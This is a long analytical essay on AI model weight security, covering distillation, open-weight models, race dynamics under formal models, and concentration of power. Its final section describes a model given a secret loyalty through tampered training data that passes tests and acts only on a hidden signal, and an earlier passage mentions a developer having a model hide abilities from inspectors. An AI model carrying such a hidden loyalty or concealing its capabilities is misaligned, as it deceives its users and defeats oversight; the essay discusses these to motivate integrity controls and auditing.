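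How much a company gains from distillation is harder to establish, because the number of questions it asks another company's model does not show how much of its own model's ability came from the answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the intense debate that followed about whether China had found a much better way to develop AI. The agencies now say that DeepSeek used answers from American models to help train R1. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).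 Brundage was less impressed with R1 and pointed out that it still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

Even so, distillation reduces the benefit of protecting the weights of a released model. A rival with enough chips and engineers can get some of the model's capabilities without stealing the weights, though later and at lower quality. A terrorist group would find this much harder, because it would still have to train a large model.

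Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. Leading developers have models more capable than any they have released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls such models high-value targets, but adds that stealing one is probably no easier than stealing a released model and may be harder. A rival that wants an unreleased model has to steal it or build its own, so weight security is hardest to get around for these models.

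Security staff can also make distillation more expensive. Developers often hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it answers, partly because it would be so useful for training other models. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

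If developers manage to block distillation, rivals will have more reason to steal weights. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Mahmood called the methods of Chinese companies and state-backed operatives "inherently escalatory" and warned that they could come to involve substantial help from China's security services. A developer that guards only its weights or only its answers may push attackers towards whichever it leaves unguarded.

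### Waiting for an open-weight model

People who can't steal or distil a model can wait for someone to publish an equally good one. Bengio and colleagues estimated from 2025 data that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. An index combining 39 such tests put the gap at about a year. In December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public closed models by some months.

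If the gap stays this small, securing model weights can keep a given level of AI capability away from criminals and terrorists for about a year at most. After that, they can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

A year could still be very useful if people use it to prepare. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the harm. Software companies could use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good. Governments could stockpile vaccines and require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

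The gap could also change. Governments might forbid companies to publish the most dangerous models, or the companies might decide to stop publishing them. The gap depends partly on security too. The agencies accuse several companies that publish open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models. Better defences against distillation might therefore keep dangerous abilities from the public for longer, even though terrorists don't distil models themselves.

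### How the benefit depends on the lead and the thief

Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0. With weak security a thief has it by month a, and with strong security by month b. By month T the thief would have an equally good model anyway, whether by building it, distilling it, downloading it or robbing someone else. Strong security then prevents

min(b, T) − min(a, T)

months of access. Here is an invented example in which weak security lets every thief in during month 1. Strong security stops criminals completely and holds off a leading state until month 10.

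| Thief | Developer's lead | Equally good model from elsewhere | Months of access prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Small | Month 8 | 7 |
| Leading state | Small | Month 5 | 4 |
| Criminal gang | Large | Month 24 | 23 |
| Leading state | Large | Month 24 | 9 |

When the lead is small, the other routes limit what security can achieve. Even a perfect defence would keep the state out for only four months, because by month 5 it has its own model. When the lead is large, a perfect defence would keep the state out for 23 months instead of nine, so SL5's very expensive measures could achieve much more. Measures against criminals help in both cases and cost far less.

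A state gains little from a few months with a model only slightly better than its own, unless AI is improving so fast that a few months make a large difference. But a group that wants to kill as many people as possible might need only a few weeks with a sufficiently capable model, so preventing it from stealing one is worth a lot even when the developer's lead is small.

The benefit of preventing tampering depends much less on the developer's lead than the benefit of preventing theft does. An attacker can't use distillation or open-weight models to alter a model that a hospital or an army already relies on. Staff who protect a model's integrity can therefore prevent serious harm even when its weights are hardly worth stealing.

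## Does protecting a model make its owner race harder or take more care?

Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that better security would make races between AI developers less intense, because a leading developer that nobody can steal from has time for safety testing. Others think security could make races worse, and they have two arguments, one about how much there is to win and one about what rivals know about each other.

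### A bigger prize

Suppose two countries are each trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If weights are easy to steal, the loser soon has a copy of the winner's model. Winning is then worth less, and losing does less damage. If nobody can steal the weights, the winner keeps its advantage and the loser has to live with a much stronger rival. A country's reason to race is the difference between the two outcomes:

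incentive to race = value of winning − value of losing.

Security raises the value of winning the race and lowers the value of losing it, so it widens the gap between the two. In an invented example, winning might be worth 100 and losing 0 when theft is impossible, but 70 and 40 when the loser can steal a copy. A country would cut far more corners to gain 100 than to gain 30.

Jordan takes this argument to its extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and AGI would arrive only if some wealthy group paid for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everybody else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world is between the two, and Jordan argues that each step towards better security makes racing more appealing.

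Jordan then points out a problem with his own argument. Several governments could probably steal an AGI from any leading developer today, so by his reasoning investors should be unwilling to pay for one. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build one. Jordan doesn't know why, and finds investment in open-source models equally mysterious.

One possible answer is that theft takes away little of what investors hope to earn. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks developers have to recover their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A spy agency that copies the model during those months takes few customers. A company that openly sold a stolen model could expect lawsuits and would need many chips to serve buyers. If this is right, better security adds little to expected profits, and the argument applies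 mainly to governments, which could get much of a model's military value by using a copy in secret.

Another answer is that investors expect developers to improve their security before they build anything a state would want badly enough to steal. In that case, investors are already assuming strong security when they invest, and the prize argument still holds.

Governments may already have enough reason to hurry. In a RAND mathematical model, states weigh the perceived advantage of reaching AGI first against the perceived risks, and the results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. A slightly larger advantage from being first makes little difference to a country that is already going as fast as it can, but it could make that country less willing to sign an agreement to slow down.

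Making it worse to lose the race may also lead to conflict. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage, and cannot steal the technology, might sabotage the rival's data centres or even go to war. Protecting weights without protecting data centres could therefore lead states to switch from theft to sabotage.

### Fear of what a rival might have

The other argument is that a country may assume the worst if it cannot see how good its rival's AI is. Suppose two countries have equally good systems, but each thinks there is a 30% chance the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be a disaster, both will speed up as a precaution. Each then notices the other speeding up and goes faster still, although both would have preferred a slower pace. A country that has stolen its rival's best model knows how good that model is and may feel less need to hurry.

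People who make this argument compare AI to nuclear weapons, since countries that can count each other's warheads have less reason to build more. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give an example from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four.

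Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on this mistake, but the dates only partly fit. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after learning the truth, so better information did not stop that race once it had begun.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make theft more dangerous. A country that steals a rival's model then has the model itself, whereas counting a rival's warheads does not give a country any of its own. Unlike a warhead, the stolen model can also help design a better one. And once two countries each have several thousand warheads, both can stop building because another thousand adds very little. Two countries with the same powerful model have no similar point at which to stop, since each has to worry that the other is using it to build the next one.

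Secrecy can also keep a race calm when rivals underestimate each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 corrected the mistake and started the space race. If AI developers don't realise how close their competitors are to very powerful AI, a theft that revealed this could alarm them in the same way.

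Weight security has only a limited effect on what rivals know about a frontier model's capabilities. Copying the model means moving terabytes of data, but a sentence is enough to describe how good it is, and a rival can learn that from a leaked document, a talkative employee or the model's public release. Restricting which employees may know about a project hides more. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that 3 to 9 months typically pass between a new capability first existing and its announcement. It expects companies to tighten internal secrecy, so that by default only leaders, security staff and a few research teams would know about the first AGI. Rivals would have most reason to fear the worst in the months before an announcement.

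### Letting rivals look but not take

A developer might be able to reassure its rivals without giving them its weights. It could let them send questions to its best model, or let inspectors see its data centres. If this worked, it would address the uncertainty, but the prize for winning would be as large as before.

But the rival cannot easily tell whether the model it is querying is the developer's strongest, or whether the developer has told the model to hide some of its abilities. A stolen copy is more convincing because the developer did not choose to show it.

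*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's proposals for managing advanced AI, considers a deal between the United States and China that would not depend on trust. The planners have to decide who may see the secrets behind the models, who gets enough real-time access to the data centres to be confident about what is happening inside them, and how quickly outsiders learn about new experiments. These decisions are difficult because information that reassures a rival can also help it. For example, a rival that learns which research method worked can avoid spending time on the failed ones.

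Inspection therefore needs good security. Inspectors must be able to confirm what a data centre is doing without taking its secrets, and the developer must not be able to tamper with the inspectors' equipment. Security engineers have relevant skills because they already build records of who ran what and systems that accept only approved software. Such work could reduce fear between rivals and make theft harder.

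Spies might do some of this verification anyway. If a developer protects its weights well but hides its progress less well, a rival's spies can report roughly what it has without being able to steal it. This would be a fairly good outcome, although neither side could plan on it.

### What happens when both sides have the same model

The main reply to the prize argument is that theft removes the leader's room to be careful. AI safety researchers have debated an example in which country X has a model that can do 90% of AI research work. Using all its computing power, X needs 4 months to train a much better model and another 4 to reach superintelligence.

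Country Y steals the first model but has only a fifth of X's computing power, so each step should take it 20 months. X knows little about Y, though, and its 80% range for one of Y's steps is 5 to 80 months, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of less than 5. X fears that Y could have superintelligence in 5 months, and X needs 8, so it spends nothing on safety that might slow it down. Y is at least as frightened of X, and neither can reliably check whether the other is keeping a promise to be careful.

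If Y had not stolen the model, it would have needed 12 to 24 months to build one as good. X would then have at least 17 months (12 + 5). Since X needs only 8 months when using all its computing power, it could use slightly more than half of that power for safety work and still finish first. It would also have more time to negotiate with Y.

However, the example mistakenly uses the range for a single step, 5 to 80 months, when Y has to take two. If the steps are either both fast or both slow, the range for the whole path is 10 to 160 months. If their speeds are independent, Y is unlikely to be fast on both, and the range is roughly 18 to 146 months (assuming that the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes). The table shows how this correction changes X's position if halving the computing power for a step doubles the time it takes.

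| Estimate of Y's speed | Months X can count on after a theft | Months X can count on without a theft | Computing power X can spare after a theft | Computing power X can spare without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 17 | None | 53% |
| Both steps fast or both slow | 10 | 22 | 20% | 64% |
| Steps independent | 18 | 30 | 56% | 73% |

X always loses 12 months to the theft, the least time Y would have needed to catch up by itself. But after the correction, the theft no longer forces X to race at full speed. If the steps are independent, X can still use more than half of its computing power for safety. However, if X were unlucky and each of its own steps took 8 months, it would need 16 months in total, and Y might again arrive first.

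X's fear also depends on why it is unsure about Y. If the reason is that nobody knows how hard the next steps are, the difficulty is the same for both countries, and a path easy enough for Y to finish in 10 months would take X only 2. X has more reason to worry if Y may have secret data centres or better researchers.

The example also assumes that a country with a fifth of the computing power works at a fifth of the speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. Y would then need about 18 months for the two steps, not 40. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at ten times, not five, which would raise Y's time to about 25 months. In both cases, the theft is more dangerous than the original 40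 months suggests, but X would still be well ahead on average.

The example shows that theft can leave a leader with less time for safety work, but not that theft makes an all-out race inevitable. The result depends on how much computing power the thief has and how pessimistic the leader is.

### Security that arrives too late

Governments will probably want strong security once AI becomes important enough to them, so people working on security now may affect when strong security arrives rather than whether it does.

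Suppose an American company, for commercial reasons and despite the risk of theft, develops a model that makes AI research ten times faster. China steals the model at once. The American government then takes charge of the company's security, and nobody can steal later models. The prize for winning is now as large as the one in the prize argument, but China has the first model and can do research much faster. The United States races to stay ahead. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

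This is a good reply to the prize argument, because in this story bad security makes the race closer without discouraging it. But it assumes strong security is possible. If states can always steal whatever they want, as some pessimists believe, models never become secure and the prize never grows.

There is also an argument against improving security in advance. A developer that discovers it has a dangerous model and poor security might have to pause work to improve its defences, which would leave time for safety research. But a developer in a close race might carry on regardless. Even if it did pause, it might do so too early to be useful, since safety researchers would probably learn more once they had very capable AI to study and use.

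### What formal models of races imply

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technology. None of the models below includes a thief who copies a rival's AI, so any conclusions drawn from them about security are inferences. They still show which features of a race would have to change for theft to affect how developers race.

#### How close the rivals are

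*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then has probability 1 − s of causing a disaster that destroys everything of value for all the teams.

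The result also depends on how much the teams mind losing to a rival. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e, and give every team the same value. If e is 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for teams that know each other's capabilities. The winner's safety is

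s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the next best. A leader with a small gap has to cut corners, because a cautious leader would be easy to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5 and there is an even chance of disaster.

Theft could change either the gap or the enmity. If the rival steals an unfinished model during the race, the gap shrinks, and a gap of 0.15 would reduce the winner's safety to 0.25. If instead every team expects to be able to steal the finished model after losing, they all mind losing less, so enmity falls. Enmity of 0.3 would raise safety to 1, eliminating the danger.

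This explains much of the disagreement about security. People who make the prize argument have in mind theft of the finished model, while people who fear a closer race have in mind theft of an earlier one. If both kinds of theft are possible, the formula implies that theft makes the winner more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

Theft may also bring more teams into the race. When every team knows the others' capabilities and the greatest possible capability is low compared with enmity, the average risk of disaster is

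1 − μ/(e(n + 1)),

where n is the number of teams and μ is the greatest possible capability. With μ at 0.5 and e at 1, the risk is about 83% with two teams and 88% with three. A thief who could not otherwise have competed therefore adds to the danger.

However, a closer race is not always more dangerous. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it found that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. One plausible reason is that a state far behind a hated rival may gamble to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that falling behind can lead to less safe development. If the country behind is the more reckless one, theft might make it more careful by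 bringing it closer to the leader.

#### How much the winner gains

Bova and colleagues used the same race to study a windfall clause, a promise by each developer to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the share is τ, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d measures how much the developers dislike the causes that receive the money. Suppose they promise half of the profits to causes they mostly approve of, so that τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Enmity falls from 0.6 to about 0.33. With a gap of 0.3, the winner's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

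This supports the prize argument, since developers take more care when the winner keeps less. But it also offers a safer way to get the same benefit. A thief who takes part of the prize also takes a dangerous model, and the formula includes only disasters caused by the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser's choices also affect the risk, each side has less reason to invest in safety because it controls only part of the result. In the simplest version of their model, with enmity at 0.9 and both sides contributing equally to the risk, safety can fall by as much as 45%.

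Gan's model gives the prize argument its clearest numbers. Three AI developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The winner gets a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. A developer will wait another month only if waiting reduces the total hazard (roughly, the chance of a catastrophe) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (how impatient they are), κ is how much an earlier arrival improves a developer's chance of the prize, and π is the prize's share of what they all stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the expression comes to about 8.3% a month. If the developers acted for their joint benefit, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

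| Race in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 75% |
| Three developers, with an early arrival half as important | 8% | 49% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 81% |
| Every finding published at once | 0.06% | 6% |

When all developers publish everything immediately, none of them can get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry. This effect is very large, and it might seem to be a reason to prefer a world in which no developer can keep a secret.

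But theft is a poor substitute for publication because it usually comes late, gives the secrets to only one party, and doesn't lead the thief to share its own discoveries in return. Gan notes that even a delay in publishing gives a developer a head start and restores part of the contest. He also leaves foreign rivals out of the model. A theft could reduce the danger if it weakened the contest between the existing developers, but it would increase the danger if it added a fourth serious competitor.

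The figures are also only illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate from data. The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan lowers that chance to 25%, the contest explains on average 44% of the extra risk from racing, down from 65%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors can be dangerous. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and its AI is more likely to cause a disaster. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each would expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

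This suggests that security could help by keeping thieves from becoming competitors. Taken further, the same reasoning supports a single national AI project, which would concentrate power. The result does not apply exactly to theft, because a foreign thief brings its own chips and engineers instead of taking a share of the existing ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it more or less dangerous, depending on the number of firms.

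#### What the rivals can see

*Racing to the precipice* contains a surprising result, which is that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this is only sometimes true. In their model two states compete, and luck plays a part. If state i has performance kᵢ, meaning its capability minus the safety it has chosen, and its rival has kⱼ, it wins with probability

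exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a small advantage matters. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

Learning how close a rival is can make a state either more or less careful. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader can take care without much risk of losing and the laggard has little hope of winning. States that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety, and this effect matters more as the race becomes more decisive. In the researchers' example, open information is safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and secrecy is safer when it is above.

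Emery-Xu and colleagues say their open-information case could describe a world in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. But espionage in that case only reveals how strong each side is and doesn't make the weaker side stronger. Their analysis therefore covers the fear of what a rival might have, but not the theft of an AI model.

They expect a race to be more decisive when people understand the technology well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly well how long the work would take, and they spent far more on speed. If AI follows this pattern, spying on a rival's progress might make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end, when security staff would be protecting the most powerful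 models.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examined whether two firms would choose to slow down without an enforced agreement. The question had become practical that September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development until safety research caught up, and the leaders of several other American AI companies supported the idea.

In their model, each firm can work at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves.

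The outcome depends on how risky racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this risk as a constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same to the firms. In an example where g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research when the rate is below 0.5, because each would gain by racing ahead. Between 0.5 and 1, they could settle into either racing or restraint. Above 1, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

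They then suppose that a firm can hide its newest AI for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that secretly races for six months while its rival keeps to a speed of 0.5 gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, restraint is stable only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Outside that range, the length of the period doesn't matter, and restraint is unstable when the risk is low and stable when it is high.

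Security that hides a developer's progress could therefore make mutual restraint harder in the middle range. Spies would shorten the period of secrecy, and a thief could also take away a cheating firm's advantage. But developers can reveal their progress without losing their weights. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow a company's internal work.

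When the firms in this model restrain themselves, the leader often waits for the other to catch up, and both then continue at a safe speed, so catching up does no harm. In the example of countries X and Y, catching up is very dangerous. The main difference is that X and Y cannot check each other's promises. A stolen AI model might encourage racing much less if reliable inspection were already in place.

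More visibility can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that decide when to stop developing AI altogether and are not sure that their rivals are rational. With little trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either do the same or stop at once. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 468*, quotes their warning that transparency is "double-edged". When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too. If both firms wait, neither stops. With moderate trust, a little more transparency can therefore rule out an early stop, and only much faster news makes one possible again. A few well-placed spies might provide just enough information to have this effect.

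### When security makes racing worse

Putting these arguments together, better weight security is likely to encourage racing when:

- the rival could steal the finished model but not the earlier ones, so that theft reduces the prize without making the race closer
- the prize is mostly military, since a thief could share much of it in secret
- each side overestimates the other, and a stolen model is the only evidence it would believe
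- the rival is far behind and desperate enough to take large risks, or to attack what it cannot steal.

It is likely to reduce racing when:

- the rival could steal an unfinished model that speeds up research and has enough chips to use it
- the leader would spend a longer lead on safety or negotiation
- theft would bring a new competitor into the race
- inspectors or other evidence can show each side what the other has.

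Whether the leader would use its extra time well is perhaps the hardest of these conditions to predict. In the example, X uses the extra 12 months for safety work because it wants to avoid a disaster. A developer that cares mainly about profit might use them to increase its lead over other companies. Many of its closest competitors are in the same country and probably aren't trying to steal its weights, so protecting the weights from foreign spies does little to relieve the pressure from those companies. The calming effect is therefore strongest when the main rival is a foreign state and the leader is cautious.

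Weight security probably does more to calm races than to worsen them. Nobody knows in advance which model will be decisive, so states that can steal weights will usually take useful models along the way, which makes the race closer. As AI does more of the research on its successors, each stolen model will help a rival more. The prize argument holds only if governments expect that they could steal the decisive model in time, and slow down because of it. Jordan's puzzle about investors suggests that weak security is not slowing companies down now.

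But the opposite result is likely enough to take seriously. A government might race harder in response to a lead that can't be stolen, and neither history nor the formal models rule this out. Someone who wants a job that does good in nearly every scenario would do better to work on systems that let rivals verify each other's progress while keeping the weights safe, since this reduces both theft and the fear of a hidden lead.

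## Does strong security give a few firms and governments too much power?

If nobody can steal a developer's lead, the developer and its government may end up with a great deal of power over everybody else. The argument that security staff contribute to this has three premises:

- Strong security keeps the best models in the hands of a few companies and governments.
- Having those models gives them a decisive advantage.
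- People outside cannot check what they do with it.

If all of this is true, someone who guards model weights is also guarding a small group's power.

### Who gets a stolen model

Stronger security does reduce the number of groups that have a frontier model, but those it keeps out are mostly foreign intelligence services and skilled criminals. Theft rarely gives the public a model, because they can't steal one themselves or pay for the chips to run it. If a gang posted its stolen copy online, terrorists would get it as well as the public.

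The public gets AI mainly because companies compete to sell it and some publish open-weight models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that competition gives companies a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A copy of a model held secretly by a foreign spy agency doesn't add to this competition.

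Research secrets differ from weights because ideas also leak between companies in the same country, which keeps those companies at similar levels of capability. Aschenbrenner, who wants the leaks stopped, predicts in Situational Awareness that stopping them would give a few American developers an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much computing power. He wants this advantage over China, but the same developers would also have it over smaller American companies, universities and the makers of open-weight models. Security staff who stop ideas from leaking therefore probably do more to concentrate AI in a few firms than those who stop thieves from copying weights.

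### From a lead to control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Davidson usually uses a more measurable definition, the ability to control over 99% of economic output indefinitely. No company is close to either. But a developer whose AI does most of its research could use each model to build a better one, and its lead might grow faster than rivals could close it.

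Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal a model at this point and use it to automate its own research, which would wipe out the American lead. In this scenario security clearly concentrates power, because the same theft would leave two great powers instead of one and stop the American developer from dominating the world.

Davidson and Hadshar mention a similar possibility in a footnote. If the United States would otherwise get far enough ahead to dominate everyone, a slower American project might leave China with a lot of power too, which would make power less concentrated. They put little weight on this because many things would have to be true at once.

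Two powers might restrain each other abroad, but this would do little to protect people from their own governments. If an American president used AI to seize permanent power, a Chinese government with the same model would not make Americans any freer. A balance between two states also brings back the danger of a close race.

Strong security does not by itself reduce the number of companies to one, either. Davidson and Hadshar note that rising training costs will push developers to merge or drop out. But they add that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, a second company could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Competition law also works against monopolies.

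Whether outsiders can restrain a powerful developer depends more on what they know about it than on who has its weights. Courts, legislators, journalists and voters restrain a company by finding out what it is doing and acting on it. They need to know what its models can do, who is using them and whose instructions the models follow. They would learn none of this from a foreign state stealing the weights, and a company could publish all of it while keeping its weights secure.

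### If the owner has bad values

Karnofsky's case for security assumes that "people with good values" should control more of the powerful systems. In the full interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he adds that they would use these systems to enforce some sort of law and order in the world. That would take a great deal of power, and he gives a good reason to doubt that the right people would have it. AI may advance so quickly that whoever leads, or whoever is least cautious, becomes very powerful, and "that could be someone really bad". He sees no reason to think that a head of state with terrible values would become nicer after gaining more power. He would work on this problem full time even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

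So the assumption may be false, as Karnofsky recognizes. But even if the owner has bad values, theft does good only if the thief can use the model, wants to oppose the owner, and prevents more harm with the model than it causes.

As an invented example, if there is a 20% chance that the owner would use the model to seize power, and a 25% chance that a theft would then stop the owner without creating an equal danger, theft would do good in 5% of cases. In another 15%, the world would have both an abusive owner and a thief with the same model. Someone who trusts developers less and foreign states more might put both chances at 50%, in which case theft would do good 25% of the time. Whether security passes the robustness test therefore depends partly on what a person thinks of the owner and the likely thief.

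Weak security is a poor way to limit a bad owner's power, because nobody can ensure that only well-meaning people steal the model. Outside inspection, competition and laws limit that power without letting criminals take the model. Someone who expects an employer to abuse its power has a strong reason not to protect that employer's models, but a much weaker reason to want models in general to be easy to steal.

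### One Western project or several

Some people want the West to have a single AGI project, partly because it might be easier to protect. Davidson and Hadshar examine what would change if the US government merged the existing developers or shut down all but the leading one.

A single project would have fewer separate security systems to defend, more money for security than any one of several projects, and closer access to the government's own experts. But China might take the merger as a sign that AGI was worth almost any effort to steal, and attack harder and sooner, before the defences were ready. The project might also be very large, which would give an attacker more people to bribe. In one example from the discussion below the post, three developers with 100 employees each merge into a project that employs 1,000 because the government adds so much money.

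Davidson and Hadshar therefore can't say whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. They think it would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which is highly capable and would try harder to steal them after a merger.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single developer has now, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best models to itself, since no rival would be selling anything as good. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president's limited attention would not be split among several AI projects. All of this would make it easier for a small group to use AI to take over the country. They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably be bad, mainly for this reason, but they call the question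 very unclear.

Readers raised several objections. One argued that with several projects, security is only as good as the weakest. If an attacker has a 50% chance of robbing a single project, it might have a 33% chance at each of three, since it would have to divide its effort. The chance that at least one loses its weights would then be

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 70%.

The result is very sensitive to how well each project can defend itself.

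| Arrangement | Chance of theft at each project | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 50% | 50% |
| Three projects, same effort against each | 50% | 88% |
| Three projects, effort divided | 33% | 70% |
| Three projects, effort divided and better defences | 20% | 49% |

Three projects are as safe as one only if each is much harder to steal from than the one would be. The formula assumes that the three attempts at theft succeed or fail independently. If all three projects used the same flawed software, an attacker who found the flaw might be able to steal from all of them, and having three projects would add less risk than the table suggests. One of the two researchers replied that security needs to be good enough rather than the best possible, and expected that the American government could provide SL4 and perhaps SL5 to two to five projects.

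Another reader thought the analysis should compare projects with equally capable models, not projects on the same date. The reader argued that a given model is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it, and a single project would guard it better, so merging should reduce theft. The reply was that the merger itself would change China's behaviour by persuading its leaders that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States intends to dominate.

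A third objection was that every project building AGI adds its own risk of accidentally creating an AI with bad aims. With six independent projects and a 5% risk at each, the chance that at least one does so is about 26%. Davidson and Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem, and that one careful developer could show the others how. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with bad aims below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it much higher has less reason to care which humans own the AI. In a later comment, one of them had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

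Security engineers could weaken one of the best arguments for merging AI developers, which is that only a single government project could protect the weights. If they make strong security cheap enough for several companies, they may help to keep power spread out. Davidson and Hadshar consider research into better security robustly good whether there is one project or several.

### Secret loyalties

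They say the same of work to prevent secret loyalties. An AI with a secret loyalty might give advice that subtly favours the people it serves, or behave normally until it receives a hidden signal. Those people could be spies, but also the developer's own leaders.

Suppose a chief executive wants a model that will one day help them take control of the company or the country. They ask one trusted engineer to add examples to the training data or change the code that selects the data. Like a model that outsiders have tampered with, the resulting model passes its tests because its loyalty to the chief executive shows only in rare situations. Customers and government departments start to rely on it. The company then uses it to help train the next model, which may inherit the loyalty.

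Integrity work makes it harder to secretly tamper with a model. Security engineers can keep a signed record of every change to the data and code, require approval from people in different teams, and store the logs where nobody can quietly delete them. They can also let an auditor confirm that the model on sale is the one the recorded process produced. These controls are meant to catch an engineer bribed by a foreign state, but they would also catch one following the chief executive's private instructions.

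Unlike a spy, a chief executive can order an exception to the rules, choose who approves changes, and dismiss anyone who objects. If the head of security answers only to the chief executive, the security team may be the most useful accomplice, since it controls the logs and knows which changes would attract attention. Requiring two people to approve a change offers little protection if both depend on the person who wants it.

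The controls are much more useful if somebody else can enforce them. The company could send copies of the logs to outside auditors as they are created, and require a board committee's consent before anyone dismisses the head of security. Government inspectors could help, but if they were the only outsiders, the government might be able to add its own loyalties to the model. Competing developers are another safeguard, because they have the skill and motive to find faults in a rival's model. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think loyalties would be easier to hide if there were only one project, although they acknowledge that fierce competition could give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks.

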